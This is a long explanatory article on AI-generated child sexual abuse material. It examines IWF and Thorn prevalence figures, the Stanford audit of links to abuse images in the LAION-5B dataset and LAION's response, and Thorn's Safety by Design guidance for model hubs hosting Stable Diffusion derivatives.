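# Child-safety advocates and AI model hubs: LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion and Safety by Design

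## Open image models and the Internet Watch Foundation's evidence of abuse

Since 2023, child-safety organisations have argued that offenders use freely downloadable image generators to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. They also argue that the companies and websites distributing those generators share responsibility. Four organisations did much of the work behind these arguments. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that searches for CSAM online, assesses it against UK law and seeks its removal. Thorn, an American non-profit founded in 2012, builds detection tools for technology companies and investigators. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, studied the abuse of online platforms. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, runs Canada's tip line for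 online child exploitation and surveys survivors.

### Models that leave the developer's hands

The generators in question are diffusion models. A user types a description, and the program starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a picture that fits the words. It relies on associations between words and images that it learned from a vast stock of captioned pictures and that are stored in a large file of numbers, called the weights. Some companies, such as Midjourney, keep the weights on their own servers and let users reach the model only through a service. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computer. The IWF and Thorn usually call these models "open-source". Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the company Runway released in October 2022, is the open-weight model at the centre of this history. Users can train it further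 or merge it with other models to make derivative models, and many upload these to model hubs, which are sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai that host models for others to download.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse a request, check each picture before delivering it and close an abuser's account. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, the company can do none of this, and the user controls the filter that came with the model. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of the technology and its harms, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) point out that no central authority can restrict a model after download. They add that keeping harmful content out of the training data gives stronger protection, though further training can undo that too. Advocates are therefore interested in what happens before the download: what goes into the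 training data, whether the developer publishes the weights, and which sites host them.

A general-purpose image model can gain the ability to produce AI-generated CSAM in two ways. It may learn directly from illegal images in its training data; Stanford researchers later found links to such images in LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion 1.5. It may also combine concepts it learned separately, an ability called compositional generalization, which lets a generator draw an astronaut on a horse without having seen one. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two even if its training data contained nothing illegal. Developers can find known illegal files by hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints so that nobody has to view the images, but this does not prevent a model from combining concepts learned from legal images.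 Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of images, can then steer it towards particular subjects, and offenders have done this with images of known victims.

### An early estimate of one percent

In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn jointly published *Generative ML and CSAM*, a paper by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on how the misuse began. They reported that an open-source community had been making adult content steadily more realistic, and that people were using the same models and techniques to produce CSAM. They expected pictures indistinguishable from photographs to become common in the very near future.

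Thorn also sampled online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse and found that photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than one percent of the CSAM files that members shared. About 66 percent of the AI images in the sample looked photorealistic. When Thorn repeated the analysis for a later case study, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the share of files had hardly changed, at around one percent, but 82.8 percent of the AI images looked photorealistic.

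Thorn gives these as percentages, without the number of files behind them, so there is no way to judge the margin of error. On their face they describe tools that improved a good deal while photographs of real abuse went on making up nearly everything in circulation. (A flat share is compatible with growth in absolute numbers, if the total was growing as well.)

### One forum, counted twice

For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (October 2023), IWF analysts identified every AI-generated image posted during September 2023 to a single CSAM forum on the dark web, the part of the web that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. They found 20,254 images. They set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were plainly legal, and twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours on the other 11,108, or about 28 seconds an image.

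They judged 2,978 to be criminal, which is 27 percent of the images assessed and about 15 percent of all the AI images on the forum that month. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give 27 percent as the share of the full 20,000, which would nearly double the criminal total. Of the criminal images, 2,562 were indecent "pseudo-photographs", computer-made images that look like photographs, which fall under the Protection of Children Act 1978. The other 416 were "prohibited images", a category under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 that covers drawings, cartoons and the like.

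Analysts returned to the same forum for thirty days from 9 March 2024, and the IWF's *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) compares their findings with the earlier ones. Category A in the table is the most serious of the three levels in UK sentencing guidelines.

| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
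| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Pseudo-photographs in Category A | 22% | 32% |
| AI videos posted | 0 | 9 |

The number of AI images users posted fell by nearly a third, but the number of criminal images rose by 18 percent. A small part of that rise could be due to a change in method, because in 2024 the analysts assessed every unique image instead of a preselected batch. The share of assessed images realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs, if they were criminal, rose from 82 to 90 percent. Views of AI threads rose by 22 percent, though the IWF could not tell whether more people were looking or the same people were looking more often.

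The IWF chose this forum rather than sampling forums at random. The forum's users preferred images of girls and milder material, and a few regular creators posted in large batches, so one prolific uploader arriving or leaving could change the totals. The IWF states all of this itself. The two counts show that thousands of criminal images were passing through one forum in a month and that the images were becoming more realistic and more severe, but they can't be used to estimate how much of this material is on the whole web.

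The IWF's ordinary caseload is a better guide to how common AI-generated material was, and its figures were much less alarming. In 2023, AI-generated content of any kind, legal or illegal, featured in 220 of the 392,660 reports that the IWF handled, or 0.06 percent. For the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States, it was 4,700 out of more than 36 million. The IWF concluded in 2024 that the rise had been gradual, not exponential.

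### From 13 videos to 3,443

The nine videos on the forum were deepfakes, or real footage altered with AI. Most of the AI videos the IWF was seeing at the time were deepfakes that placed a child's face over existing abuse footage or adult pornography, according to the IWF's *AI advances could lead to more child sexual abuse videos, watchdog warns* (2024). Only a handful were wholly synthetic, and these were crude and about 20 seconds long, while the deepfakes could already be convincing.

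Fully synthetic video had caught up within eighteen months. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF correctly calculates this as a 26,385 percent increase, but the count is more useful because the percentage mostly reflects how few videos there were in 2024. The AI videos were also more severe than criminal videos made without AI, with 65 percent in Category A compared with 43 percent. In the 2023 forum study, AI images had been spread across the severity categories in about the same proportions as CSAM in general.

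The overall total grew far less. *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives the IWF's 2024 figure as 7,063 realistic images and videos, so the 2025 total was about 14 percent higher. If the two years' figures are comparable, subtracting the videos leaves roughly 7,050 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, a fall of about a third. This is hard to square with the foreword to the 2026 report, in which the IWF's chief executive writes that volume and severity have increased "exponentially" since October 2023. The number of webpages that the IWF acted on did rise from 51 in 2023 to 245 in 2024, but the change in 2025 was more a shift to video than an increase in all types of material.

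The number of still images has since risen again. In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. At that rate, the total for 2026 will also exceed the total for 2024.

All of these annual counts depend on what analysts can recognise. They record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata (information stored inside the file) indicates that it is, and the IWF accepts that it has probably logged some synthetic images as photographs. The official count therefore falls further below the true number as generators improve. In 2023 the IWF noted that it could raise its numbers by sending analysts to places where AI material was likely, but they would then spend less time on places full of photographs of real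 abuse. The number of files is also a poor measure of the number of offenders, because people who generate images tend to share them in bulk. The IWF has continued to describe AI material as a relatively small share of what it handles.

American figures have risen much more steeply, but they are even less closely tied to actual images. NCMEC received over 400,000 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), up from 4,700 in 2023. These are tips, several of which may concern the same child or file, and many do not establish what part AI played.

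### How much of this traces to open models

The counts so far don't show which software made the images, but the IWF has consistently pointed to open-source models. In 2023 it wrote that offenders "overwhelmingly" favoured open-source technology because they could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2024 it called open models the main threat. In 2026 it still called them the tool of choice, and reported that some offender forums ban members who try to use commercial cloud services, for fear that the activity could identify them. Thorn names a specific model. It says that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with extra training on adult sexual content remained the most popular means of generating CSAM in dark-web communities. Analysts at both organisations read these forums as part of their work and are well placed to know, but outsiders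 cannot check their claims because neither organisation has published a breakdown by model.

The IWF's 2024 report includes a metadata analysis of the 12,148 images in its second forum study. Of these, 1,675 (about 14 percent) carried useful metadata, and 1,290 of those recorded which base model the creator had used. At least 897, or 70 percent of the 1,290, came from a model that was free to download from public sites. The rest may have come from models that offenders had fine-tuned on CSAM. The proportions were similar among the criminal images alone. This is evidence that creators used publicly available models, but it covers only about a tenth of the images, and the IWF warns that those probably came from the same few people. The published version blacks out the names of the download sites. Even with the names restored, a model's presence on a hub would not prove that a given offender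 downloaded it there.

Offenders also share models with each other. In 2023 the IWF found just over 100 posts on one forum claiming to share models fine-tuned for CSAM, and in December 2025 it found 202 such models on another, some of them built to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. A hub that cleaned up its listings would not directly affect this sharing, but it could make the base models it depends on harder to find.

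The IWF made eight recommendations in 2023 that touched on hosting only indirectly, and none addressed model hubs. It asked technology companies to prohibit the generation of CSAM in their terms of use, and search engines to stop listing links to fine-tuned models known to be connected to CSAM. It wanted regulators to oversee models before developers sold them or released them openly. It also asked the government for a review of the law and permission to inspect training datasets. The IWF did note that it was unclear whether it, a regulator or the police could require a legitimate model-sharing site to take down a model fine-tuned on CSAM. This question would dominate the later argument about model hubs.

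By July 2024 the IWF was asking for new offences, including one for using personal data to build models that facilitate AI-generated CSAM, and for a ban on "nudifying" tools, which turn a clothed photograph into a sexual one. It also wanted rigorous testing of every model released to the public. By then Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power for Stable Diffusion, had joined the IWF as a member, and LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, had opened contact with it. In 2026, with a UK offence covering CSAM image generators close to becoming law, the IWF called for governments to make testing before release mandatory. Testing an open-weight model before release is crucial because the developer cannot recall copies afterwards, but the requirement would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

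### The harms, and how firm the evidence is

Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe seven "known and potential" harms of AI-generated CSAM, but don't always say which are known and which are potential. They draw mostly on reports by charities and companies, on journalism, and on research that predates current image generators. Portnoff, who contributed to the review in a personal capacity, is Thorn's vice president of data science and a co-author of the June 2023 report. The review is therefore not an independent check on the advocates' case.

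Re-victimisation is the best documented of the harms, at least as far as offenders' behaviour is concerned. IWF analysts see images of the same children for years and recognise them in new, synthetic scenes. One is a survivor the IWF calls Olivia, whose images analysts saw at least 347 times in three months in 2018. By 2024, when she had long been free of her abuser, anyone could download a model for generating new images of her at no cost. The effect on survivors is less well studied. According to the review, which draws on older findings about the circulation of abuse photographs, it is not yet clear whether AI material produces a distinct pattern of trauma. In one of those older findings, a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that the IWF cites, nearly 70 percent of survivors lived in constant fear that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30 percent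 said it had happened. Convincing synthetic images are very likely to feed the same fear.

Other direct evidence concerns children who had never been in abuse images before. One in ten minors in a Thorn survey knew of peers who had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. A British service through which under-18s can report sexual images of themselves had received 420 reports by autumn 2026 of images that the children believed to be faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), which relays The Guardian. Surveys and self-reports have weaknesses, but these come from different places and all suggest that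 people are making fake sexual images of real children. They cannot show how many of the images came from open-weight models, because many would have come from nudifying apps and a child cannot tell which model an app uses.

The claim that synthetic images slow the identification of real victims is plausible, because investigators who cannot tell whether a child exists must spend time finding out, which leaves less time for real children. Platforms add to the work when they pass on material without saying whether it is AI-generated. Police have already encountered an offender who passed off real images as AI-made, and a check against the UK's national database of abuse images showed that they were real. But the review cites no measurement of the delay. In 2023 the IWF also thought its own analysts were unlikely to refer a virtual child to the police, because they refer a case only when they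 have identifying details such as a name or school.

The least settled question is whether AI-generated CSAM leads people to abuse children in person. The IWF wrote in 2026 that it increases the risk of contact offending. Support for this claim includes a 2021 survey of CSAM users on the dark web, in which 37 percent of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing such material. The respondents were volunteers, the survey predates the generators, and it cannot separate the effect of the images from people's existing inclinations. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write more cautiously that AI material "may" serve as a gateway. They acknowledge population studies in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, coincided with lower rates of sexual offending, but discount them because natural experiments are hard to interpret. The objection is fair, though it applies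 about as strongly to the surveys that support their view. In responding to those who propose synthetic images as a harmless substitute, they rely more on other harms, especially to identifiable children, than on proof of escalation. They leave room for research into tightly controlled synthetic material that neither depicts nor derives from any real child, and they place the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI-generated CSAM is harmless.

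## The Stanford audit of LAION-5B and the dispute over its findings

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures, each paired with the picture's caption. The pictures stay on the sites that host them. The German non-profit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) compiled the list, and Stability AI funded the work, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). In December 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that some of the addresses led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION accepted this and took the dataset down, but it disputes the scale of the problem and objects to how Stanford disclosed it. How much the illegal images affected Stable Diffusion is a separate question that is harder to answer.

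### Links, captions and a keyword filter

LAION extracted image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with each image's "alt text", the description a page supplies for people who cannot see the image. It then used software to compare each description with its image and dropped the pairs that clearly did not match. For the rest, it recorded the caption, the image's dimensions and a few automatic estimates, including the likelihood that the image was "not safe for work". In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel explained that anyone who wanted to train a model had to fetch the images from their original sites. Because links go dead, an outsider can no longer reconstruct exactly which images a company downloaded in 2022.

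LAION filtered the list before releasing it, using a machine-learning model to judge what each image showed and removing images that matched a list of unwanted terms. In a statement on the day it withdrew the dataset, LAION (2023) described its filters as "rigorous". Thiel was more critical, because some of the terms were legal concepts that an image model has no good way of recognising. He told Hendrix that LAION could have removed every already known image while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation.

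People had suspected a problem for some time. In 2021 LAION's lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to eliminate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported an entry to Hugging Face because its caption seemed to refer to paedophilia. Seven months later, a LAION engineer replied that the link was dead and that he had removed it anyway. When the AI researcher Alex Champandard publicised the delay, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist answered that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the dataset "and none has been found". Champandard's tip led Thiel to investigate. 404 Media has reported this history in some detail.

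LAION submitted its paper on the dataset to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where reviewers raised severe ethical concerns about copyrighted and harmful material. According to *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* (Gupta, 2024), the ethics reviewers still recommended acceptance because LAION would distribute the dataset whatever they decided. LAION's paper won the prize for best paper in its track.

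### Searching for images that researchers may not view

In the United States it is a federal crime to view, search for or possess CSAM, even by accident, with no general exception for researchers. This is one reason the suspicions had remained anecdotal. Thiel's team started in September 2023 by scanning the examples that had prompted the tip, and got no matches. They then needed a way to search the rest. Their scanning service accepted five addresses a second by default, and at that rate the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years.

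The Stanford team narrowed the search by starting with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. They sent those addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that fetches each picture itself, so no pictures passed through Stanford's computers. PhotoDNA uses perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture. When it reported a match, the team forwarded the address to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully look at such images. The staff confirmed the match, rejected it, or recorded that they could not judge the person's age.

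The team then used the confirmed matches to find others. An image model represents each picture as a long series of numbers, and pictures with similar subjects have similar numbers. The team searched for the entries closest to the confirmed matches and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. For those that PhotoDNA did not recognise, they used a Thorn classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar picture is CSAM, and the Canadian Centre checked the most likely ones. Finally, they compared the exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC. This method misses altered copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, but with billions of entries to compare, the team still found known images.

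The confirmed cases are strong evidence because each method covers some of the weaknesses of the others, and the people who confirmed the images were independent of those who searched for them. The combined approach is much less useful for estimating the total number of such images.

### 3,226, 1,008 and the stray 1,679

The team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, and found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) noted that some of the 1,008 were the same image listed more than once. These numbers can't be extrapolated to the full dataset because Thiel deliberately searched where he expected to find illegal images.

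He nevertheless considered the result a significant undercount. Lists of known images are incomplete, classifiers make mistakes, and about 30 percent of the addresses his team checked were already offline. In the Hendrix interview he first suggested that the true number might be 30 to 50 percent higher, then gave a "gut feeling" of two to five times what he had found. The validated images alone do not number in the thousands, so his report's most quoted sentence, that anyone who held a populated copy of LAION-5B in late 2023 possessed "thousands of illegal images", depends on the unconfirmed cases or on this expected undercount.

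Some outlets gave a different count. David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*, reported at least 1,679 illegal images, and Gupta repeated the figure. Heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives 1,673. But Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) gave 1,008 on the day of publication. Stanford's catalogue entry for Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, lists six modifications between 21 and 26 December and a seventh in April 2024, but does not describe the changes. David's article is dated 20 December, before the first modification, so if a revision explains the discrepancy, the higher figure probably came from the original version or from a draft that journalists saw in advance. This is a guess, and 1,008, which LAION also uses, is the safer figure.

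### What Thiel asked for

Thiel advised anyone who held LAION-5B, or a dataset derived from it, to delete it or to clean it with the help of a child-safety organisation. Cleaning was harder than he had expected because holders store these datasets in systems that log every change, so removing only the illegal links would turn the log into a directory of them. He concluded that any version still in use would need much broader cuts, for instance to explicit material or to pictures of children.

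The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* advised people building new datasets to check images against lists of known CSAM, either with tools such as PhotoDNA or through bodies such as NCMEC. Thiel also questioned whether developers should train on any photograph of a child, however innocent, without the family's consent.

He asked Hugging Face, which distributed copies of the dataset, for better ways to report and remove links to abusive material. The company replied that it regularly worked with regulators and child-safety groups to do this (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*).

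Thiel's most lasting recommendation was that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 should be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible" unless safety measures had been applied to them. Coverage of the report often omitted that condition. Thiel himself spoke more broadly in the Hendrix interview, calling the 1.5 models a clear net negative and saying people should move on from "a toxic base-level model".

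### LAION's cleaned dataset

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its audit, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It planned to restore the datasets in the second half of January, but the work took eight months, and LAION (2024) announced the replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August.

LAION cleaned the dataset using exact hashes it had originally computed in early 2023 to detect malicious images swapped in at existing links. It compared these hashes with lists from its partners, so its staff never had to open a suspect link.

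| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Sum of the three | | 2,861 |
| Links removed, counting each once | | 2,236 |

LAION's announcement lists the three numbers as though they added up to 2,236, but they add up to 2,861. The extra 625 are repeat matches, where the same link appeared on more than one list. The 2,236 links make up about one in 2.6 million of the links in the dataset.

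LAION dealt with the directory problem by removing the illegal links along with a far larger number of others, so that nearly all the differences between the old dataset and a new one are irrelevant. It released two versions, one with about 65 million entries removed and a stricter one with about 176 million removed, including most of the adult material. LAION also deleted any entries matching 399 links that Human Rights Watch had flagged as potentially revealing private information about children, though the pictures were legal.

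LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. The first statement is sound if one reads it narrowly. Some matched links were certainly dead by 2024, so the number of live links to images on the partners' lists was probably lower. But the figure does not bound the amount of CSAM in the dataset. Exact hashes miss any copy that someone has cropped or compressed, and no list contains an image that nobody has ever reported. Thiel's 3,226 suspected instances already exceed the supposed ceiling. Even the 3,114 hashes he supplied produced only 1,714 matches, a gap that LAION does not explain. (Websites that re-encoded their pictures between LAION's hashing and Thiel's scan could account for some of it.)

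LAION's argument that the 1,228 links beyond Thiel's 1,008 were very likely dead has a similar weakness. LAION reasons that Thiel had used the same Canadian data and would have found them if they had been live. But he scanned a small fraction of the dataset, so he could easily have missed a live link.

LAION has a point about scale. Its partners' lists held some 16 million hashes, and if the dataset had contained tens of thousands of known images, even exact matching should have found more than it did. Both sides' evidence is consistent with a total in the low thousands of known images. No one knows how much previously unidentified material the dataset contained.

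According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements but had a reservation. Soon after the audit, he had said that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", which changes to the dataset could not affect.

### Who should have heard first

LAION also complained that it learned of the audit from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or even months. Security researchers usually tell the affected organisation first and give it time to fix the problem. Gizmodo reported that LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy of the report, which fits LAION's account if a journalist supplied the copy.

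Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not been in touch with LAION before the release. He said he did not mean the study as "some kind of gotcha" for anyone involved. His team had reported the web addresses to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, the organisations best placed to get the pictures themselves taken down.

LAION seems to be right on the narrow point of timing. It withdrew the dataset within a day of hearing about the problem, and could presumably have done so in the autumn if Stanford had contacted it. Thiel had some reason to doubt that a private warning would work, because the person who brought him the problem had failed to get anyone to act. Neither a private warning nor publication would have recovered copies people had already downloaded.

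### Whether the illegal images changed the models

Nobody has published a count of the flagged images in the data that trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, but LAION's breakdown gives a rough idea. Early Stable Diffusion models were trained mainly on the English-captioned part of LAION-5B, which contained 1,257 of the 2,861 matches, or 44 percent. Allowing for overlap between the lists, that is between 788 and 1,257 links. The developers then favoured a smaller selection, LAION-Aesthetics, made up of pictures that software predicted people would find attractive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion to this selection, but LAION gives no separate count of the flagged images in it.

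Stability AI replied that it had trained its models on "a filtered subset" of LAION-5B and fine-tuned them afterwards "to mitigate residual behaviors". It added that Runway had released version 1.5 and that it disagreed with that decision. When The Register asked whether the subset had contained CSAM, the company would not say. Thiel maintained that the first models were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset, including the material LAION had scored as explicit, which contained most of the CSAM he found. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was therefore very likely trained on some illegal images. Their number is unknown, and in the English part of the dataset the matched links amount to fewer than one pair in a million.

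Thiel's report was more careful than much of the coverage about whether so few images could affect a model. He conceded that the CSAM did not necessarily have a drastic effect on the output beyond the model's ability to combine the separate concepts of children and sexual activity, but thought "it likely does still exert influence". His main reason was that the dataset contained repeated images of the same victims. Models can memorise pictures that recur, while a picture that occurs once among billions leaves little trace. A model might then reproduce the likeness of a particular abused child, a separate danger from its ability to produce CSAM at all.

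Gupta extends the memorisation argument by proposing that the law treat model weights as potential reproductions of the original images. This is most persuasive for models that an offender has fine-tuned on a collection of CSAM. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 it remains a hypothesis, because Thiel searched the dataset but did not compare models trained with and without the illegal images. It is hard to see how anyone could lawfully run that comparison, since checking the result would mean generating CSAM.

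Later work suggests that compositional generalization, a model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately, matters more. Thorn's case study for Partnership on AI (2024) attributes the risk from Stable Diffusion 1.5 both to CSAM in the training data and to the presence of adult content alongside ordinary pictures of children. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Cretu and colleagues (2025) examined removing all pictures of children from the training data, a much more drastic remedy than LAION's removal of two thousand illegal links. They found that it gives only limited protection and that users can get around it, according to CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. On this evidence, LAION's remedy is unlikely to be enough, and a generator built from the less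 strict version of Re-LAION-5B, which still contains adult material and pictures of children, could have much the same capability as one built from the original.

However, the case for removing the images does not depend on their effect on a model. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that for a child whose abuse images have circulated, having them excluded from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, "is massive". Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre expected victims to be disgusted but perhaps not very surprised.

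Thiel could carry out the audit only because LAION had published its list. He suspected that other companies' training data had the same problem to varying degrees, and wanted developers who kept their data closed to open it to inspection. Developers have since become more secretive. Stability AI described the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, only as "a wide variety of data, including synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* suggests that the scrutiny LAION faced may be one reason for this secrecy.

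## What Safety by Design asks of hosting platforms, and what signatories did

In July 2023, two months before Stanford began searching LAION-5B, Thorn started bringing AI companies together to agree on how to keep their products from producing CSAM. Its partner was All Tech Is Human, which connects people working on responsible technology. They called the approach Safety by Design, which means building in protections during development, release and maintenance instead of adding them after harm has occurred. In April 2024 they announced that leading companies had committed to a shared set of principles, and published a longer paper on how to put them into practice.

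### Who committed and who co-wrote

The companies that committed only partly overlap with those that wrote the paper. In the announcement, Thorn (2024) named nine committed companies: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. In an updated version, Thorn (2024) also listed Amazon, from April, and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, from July.

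Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) lists Amazon's AWS AI, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and the outsourcing company Teleperformance as co-authors. Hugging Face thus co-authored a detailed account of what model hubs should do, but it did not commit to the principles. It was still not on the list of signatories when Thorn published its first annual report in October 2025. Runway, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5, is not on that list either, although McDowell (2026), writing for the company in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, says its approach "closely aligns" with the principles.

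The principles cover a model's development, deployment and maintenance. During development, companies promise to keep CSAM out of the training data, address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, test for abusive capabilities and make generated images traceable. When they deploy a model, they promise to guard their services against abuse, host models responsibly and provide child-safety information about them. Afterwards, they promise to maintain those protections, remove models and services built for abuse, and invest in research.

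Companies that host other developers' models make a loose promise to do so "in a way that minimizes the hosting of models that generate AIG-CSAM" (Thorn's abbreviation for AI-generated CSAM) and to have clear rules against such models. The paper's recommended mitigations are more detailed, but they were optional. The annual report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), distinguishes companies that committed only to the principles from those that also committed to the mitigations.

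### What a model hub should do with an upload

A third-party host, in the paper's terms, is a platform for models that outside developers built, while a first-party host offers only its own. Before listing a model, a third-party host should test it, where possible, for its ability to produce AI-generated CSAM. An appendix sorts image and video models into these categories:

| Category | What the model can do | What follows for hosting |
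|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot produce AI-generated CSAM | No bar |
| 2a | Can produce it when a user explicitly asks | Do not host until someone has added safeguards |
| 2b | Can produce it inadvertently, without an explicit request | The same as for 2a |
| 2c | Someone has optimised it to produce AI-generated CSAM | Never host |

If it is not feasible to retrain or edit a model in 2a or 2b, the host may not offer it for download but may still run it on its own servers, where the host can filter requests.

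Category 2a covers models even if nobody intended harm, and a general-purpose model may fall into it through compositional generalization alone. Taken literally, the paper would have model hubs stop offering such models for download until someone had fixed them. No other part of the scheme has larger consequences for open-weight models.

Safety by Design accepts that hubs often cannot test models, and says they should then require developers to complete a child-safety section in the model card, the short document that describes a model's training, uses and risks. The suggested questions cover whether the training data contained CSAM, whether it mixed adult and child imagery and why, what detection tools the developer ran, and whether the model has a safety filter. They also cover whether anyone has red-teamed the model, meaning deliberately tried to make it produce harmful output. The hub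 uses the answers to judge whether the model is likely to fall into 2a or 2b, then either lists it or asks for safeguards first.

The model-card section is a weak substitute for testing. The paper rates testing before release as a "significant" measure and the model-card section as only "incremental". Uploaders have an incentive to give reassuring answers, and someone who fine-tuned a model at home may not know what the original developer trained it on. Portnoff and Simpson suggest that a host could refuse models whose answers lack detail or look false, which would at least catch careless uploaders.

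After listing a model, the hub should give users a way to report models that generate abuse imagery. It should also apply the same assessment to models it hosted before it had any of these procedures, and remove anything in 2c. To help, Thorn keeps a list of exact hashes of known Category 2 models, though it warns that the list covers only some of the models in the category.

Suppose a hub receives an unfamiliar derivative model from an unknown uploader, who describes it as a general photographic model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The hub checks the file against Thorn's list and refuses the upload if it matches. If it doesn't, the hub knows only that nobody has listed this exact file. Staff find nothing in the name, description or sample pictures to suggest that the uploader built the model for abuse. The hub's lawyers advise against testing, so the hub sends the uploader the model-card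 questions. The uploader replies that all the pictures added in fine-tuning were of adults, that there is no filter and that nobody has tested the model.

Even if every one of these answers is honest, the derivative is probably in 2a, because the base model had already learned from pictures of children and from adult material. The hub should ask for safeguards or run the model only on its own servers, and turn the model away if it can do neither. The same reasoning applies to nearly every unmodified derivative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a hub that followed the paper would in effect be deciding about the whole family.

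Caution has drawbacks, some of which Thorn and its co-authors discuss. Developers who clean their training data too aggressively may make a model worse at legitimate tasks. Automated filters can be biased, for instance by detecting abuse images of light-skinned children more reliably than those of dark-skinned children, so the paper recommends checking their performance across demographic groups. Filters also produce false alarms, so it recommends human review and a way to appeal. The paper does not estimate how many harmless models a cautious hub would refuse, though the number could be very large with a category as wide as 2a.

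### Testing for something nobody may lawfully produce

The direct way to test whether a model can produce CSAM is to prompt it to, but a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime. The paper tells companies to consult lawyers and offers two ways of testing indirectly.

One method is to check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. If it does both well and is generally good at combining concepts, it can probably produce CSAM too. The paper describes this as an open area of research. The method doesn't require anyone to make an illegal image, but its result is only an inference, and it would flag many ordinary models.

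The other method is to connect the generator directly to a classifier that recognises CSAM, so that the tester receives a score and no picture appears. This comes closer to measuring the capability, but it depends on a classifier that works well on AI-generated material, and the tester still has to send the model a request for something illegal. Lawyers would also have to assess whether a court would accept that no image had existed.

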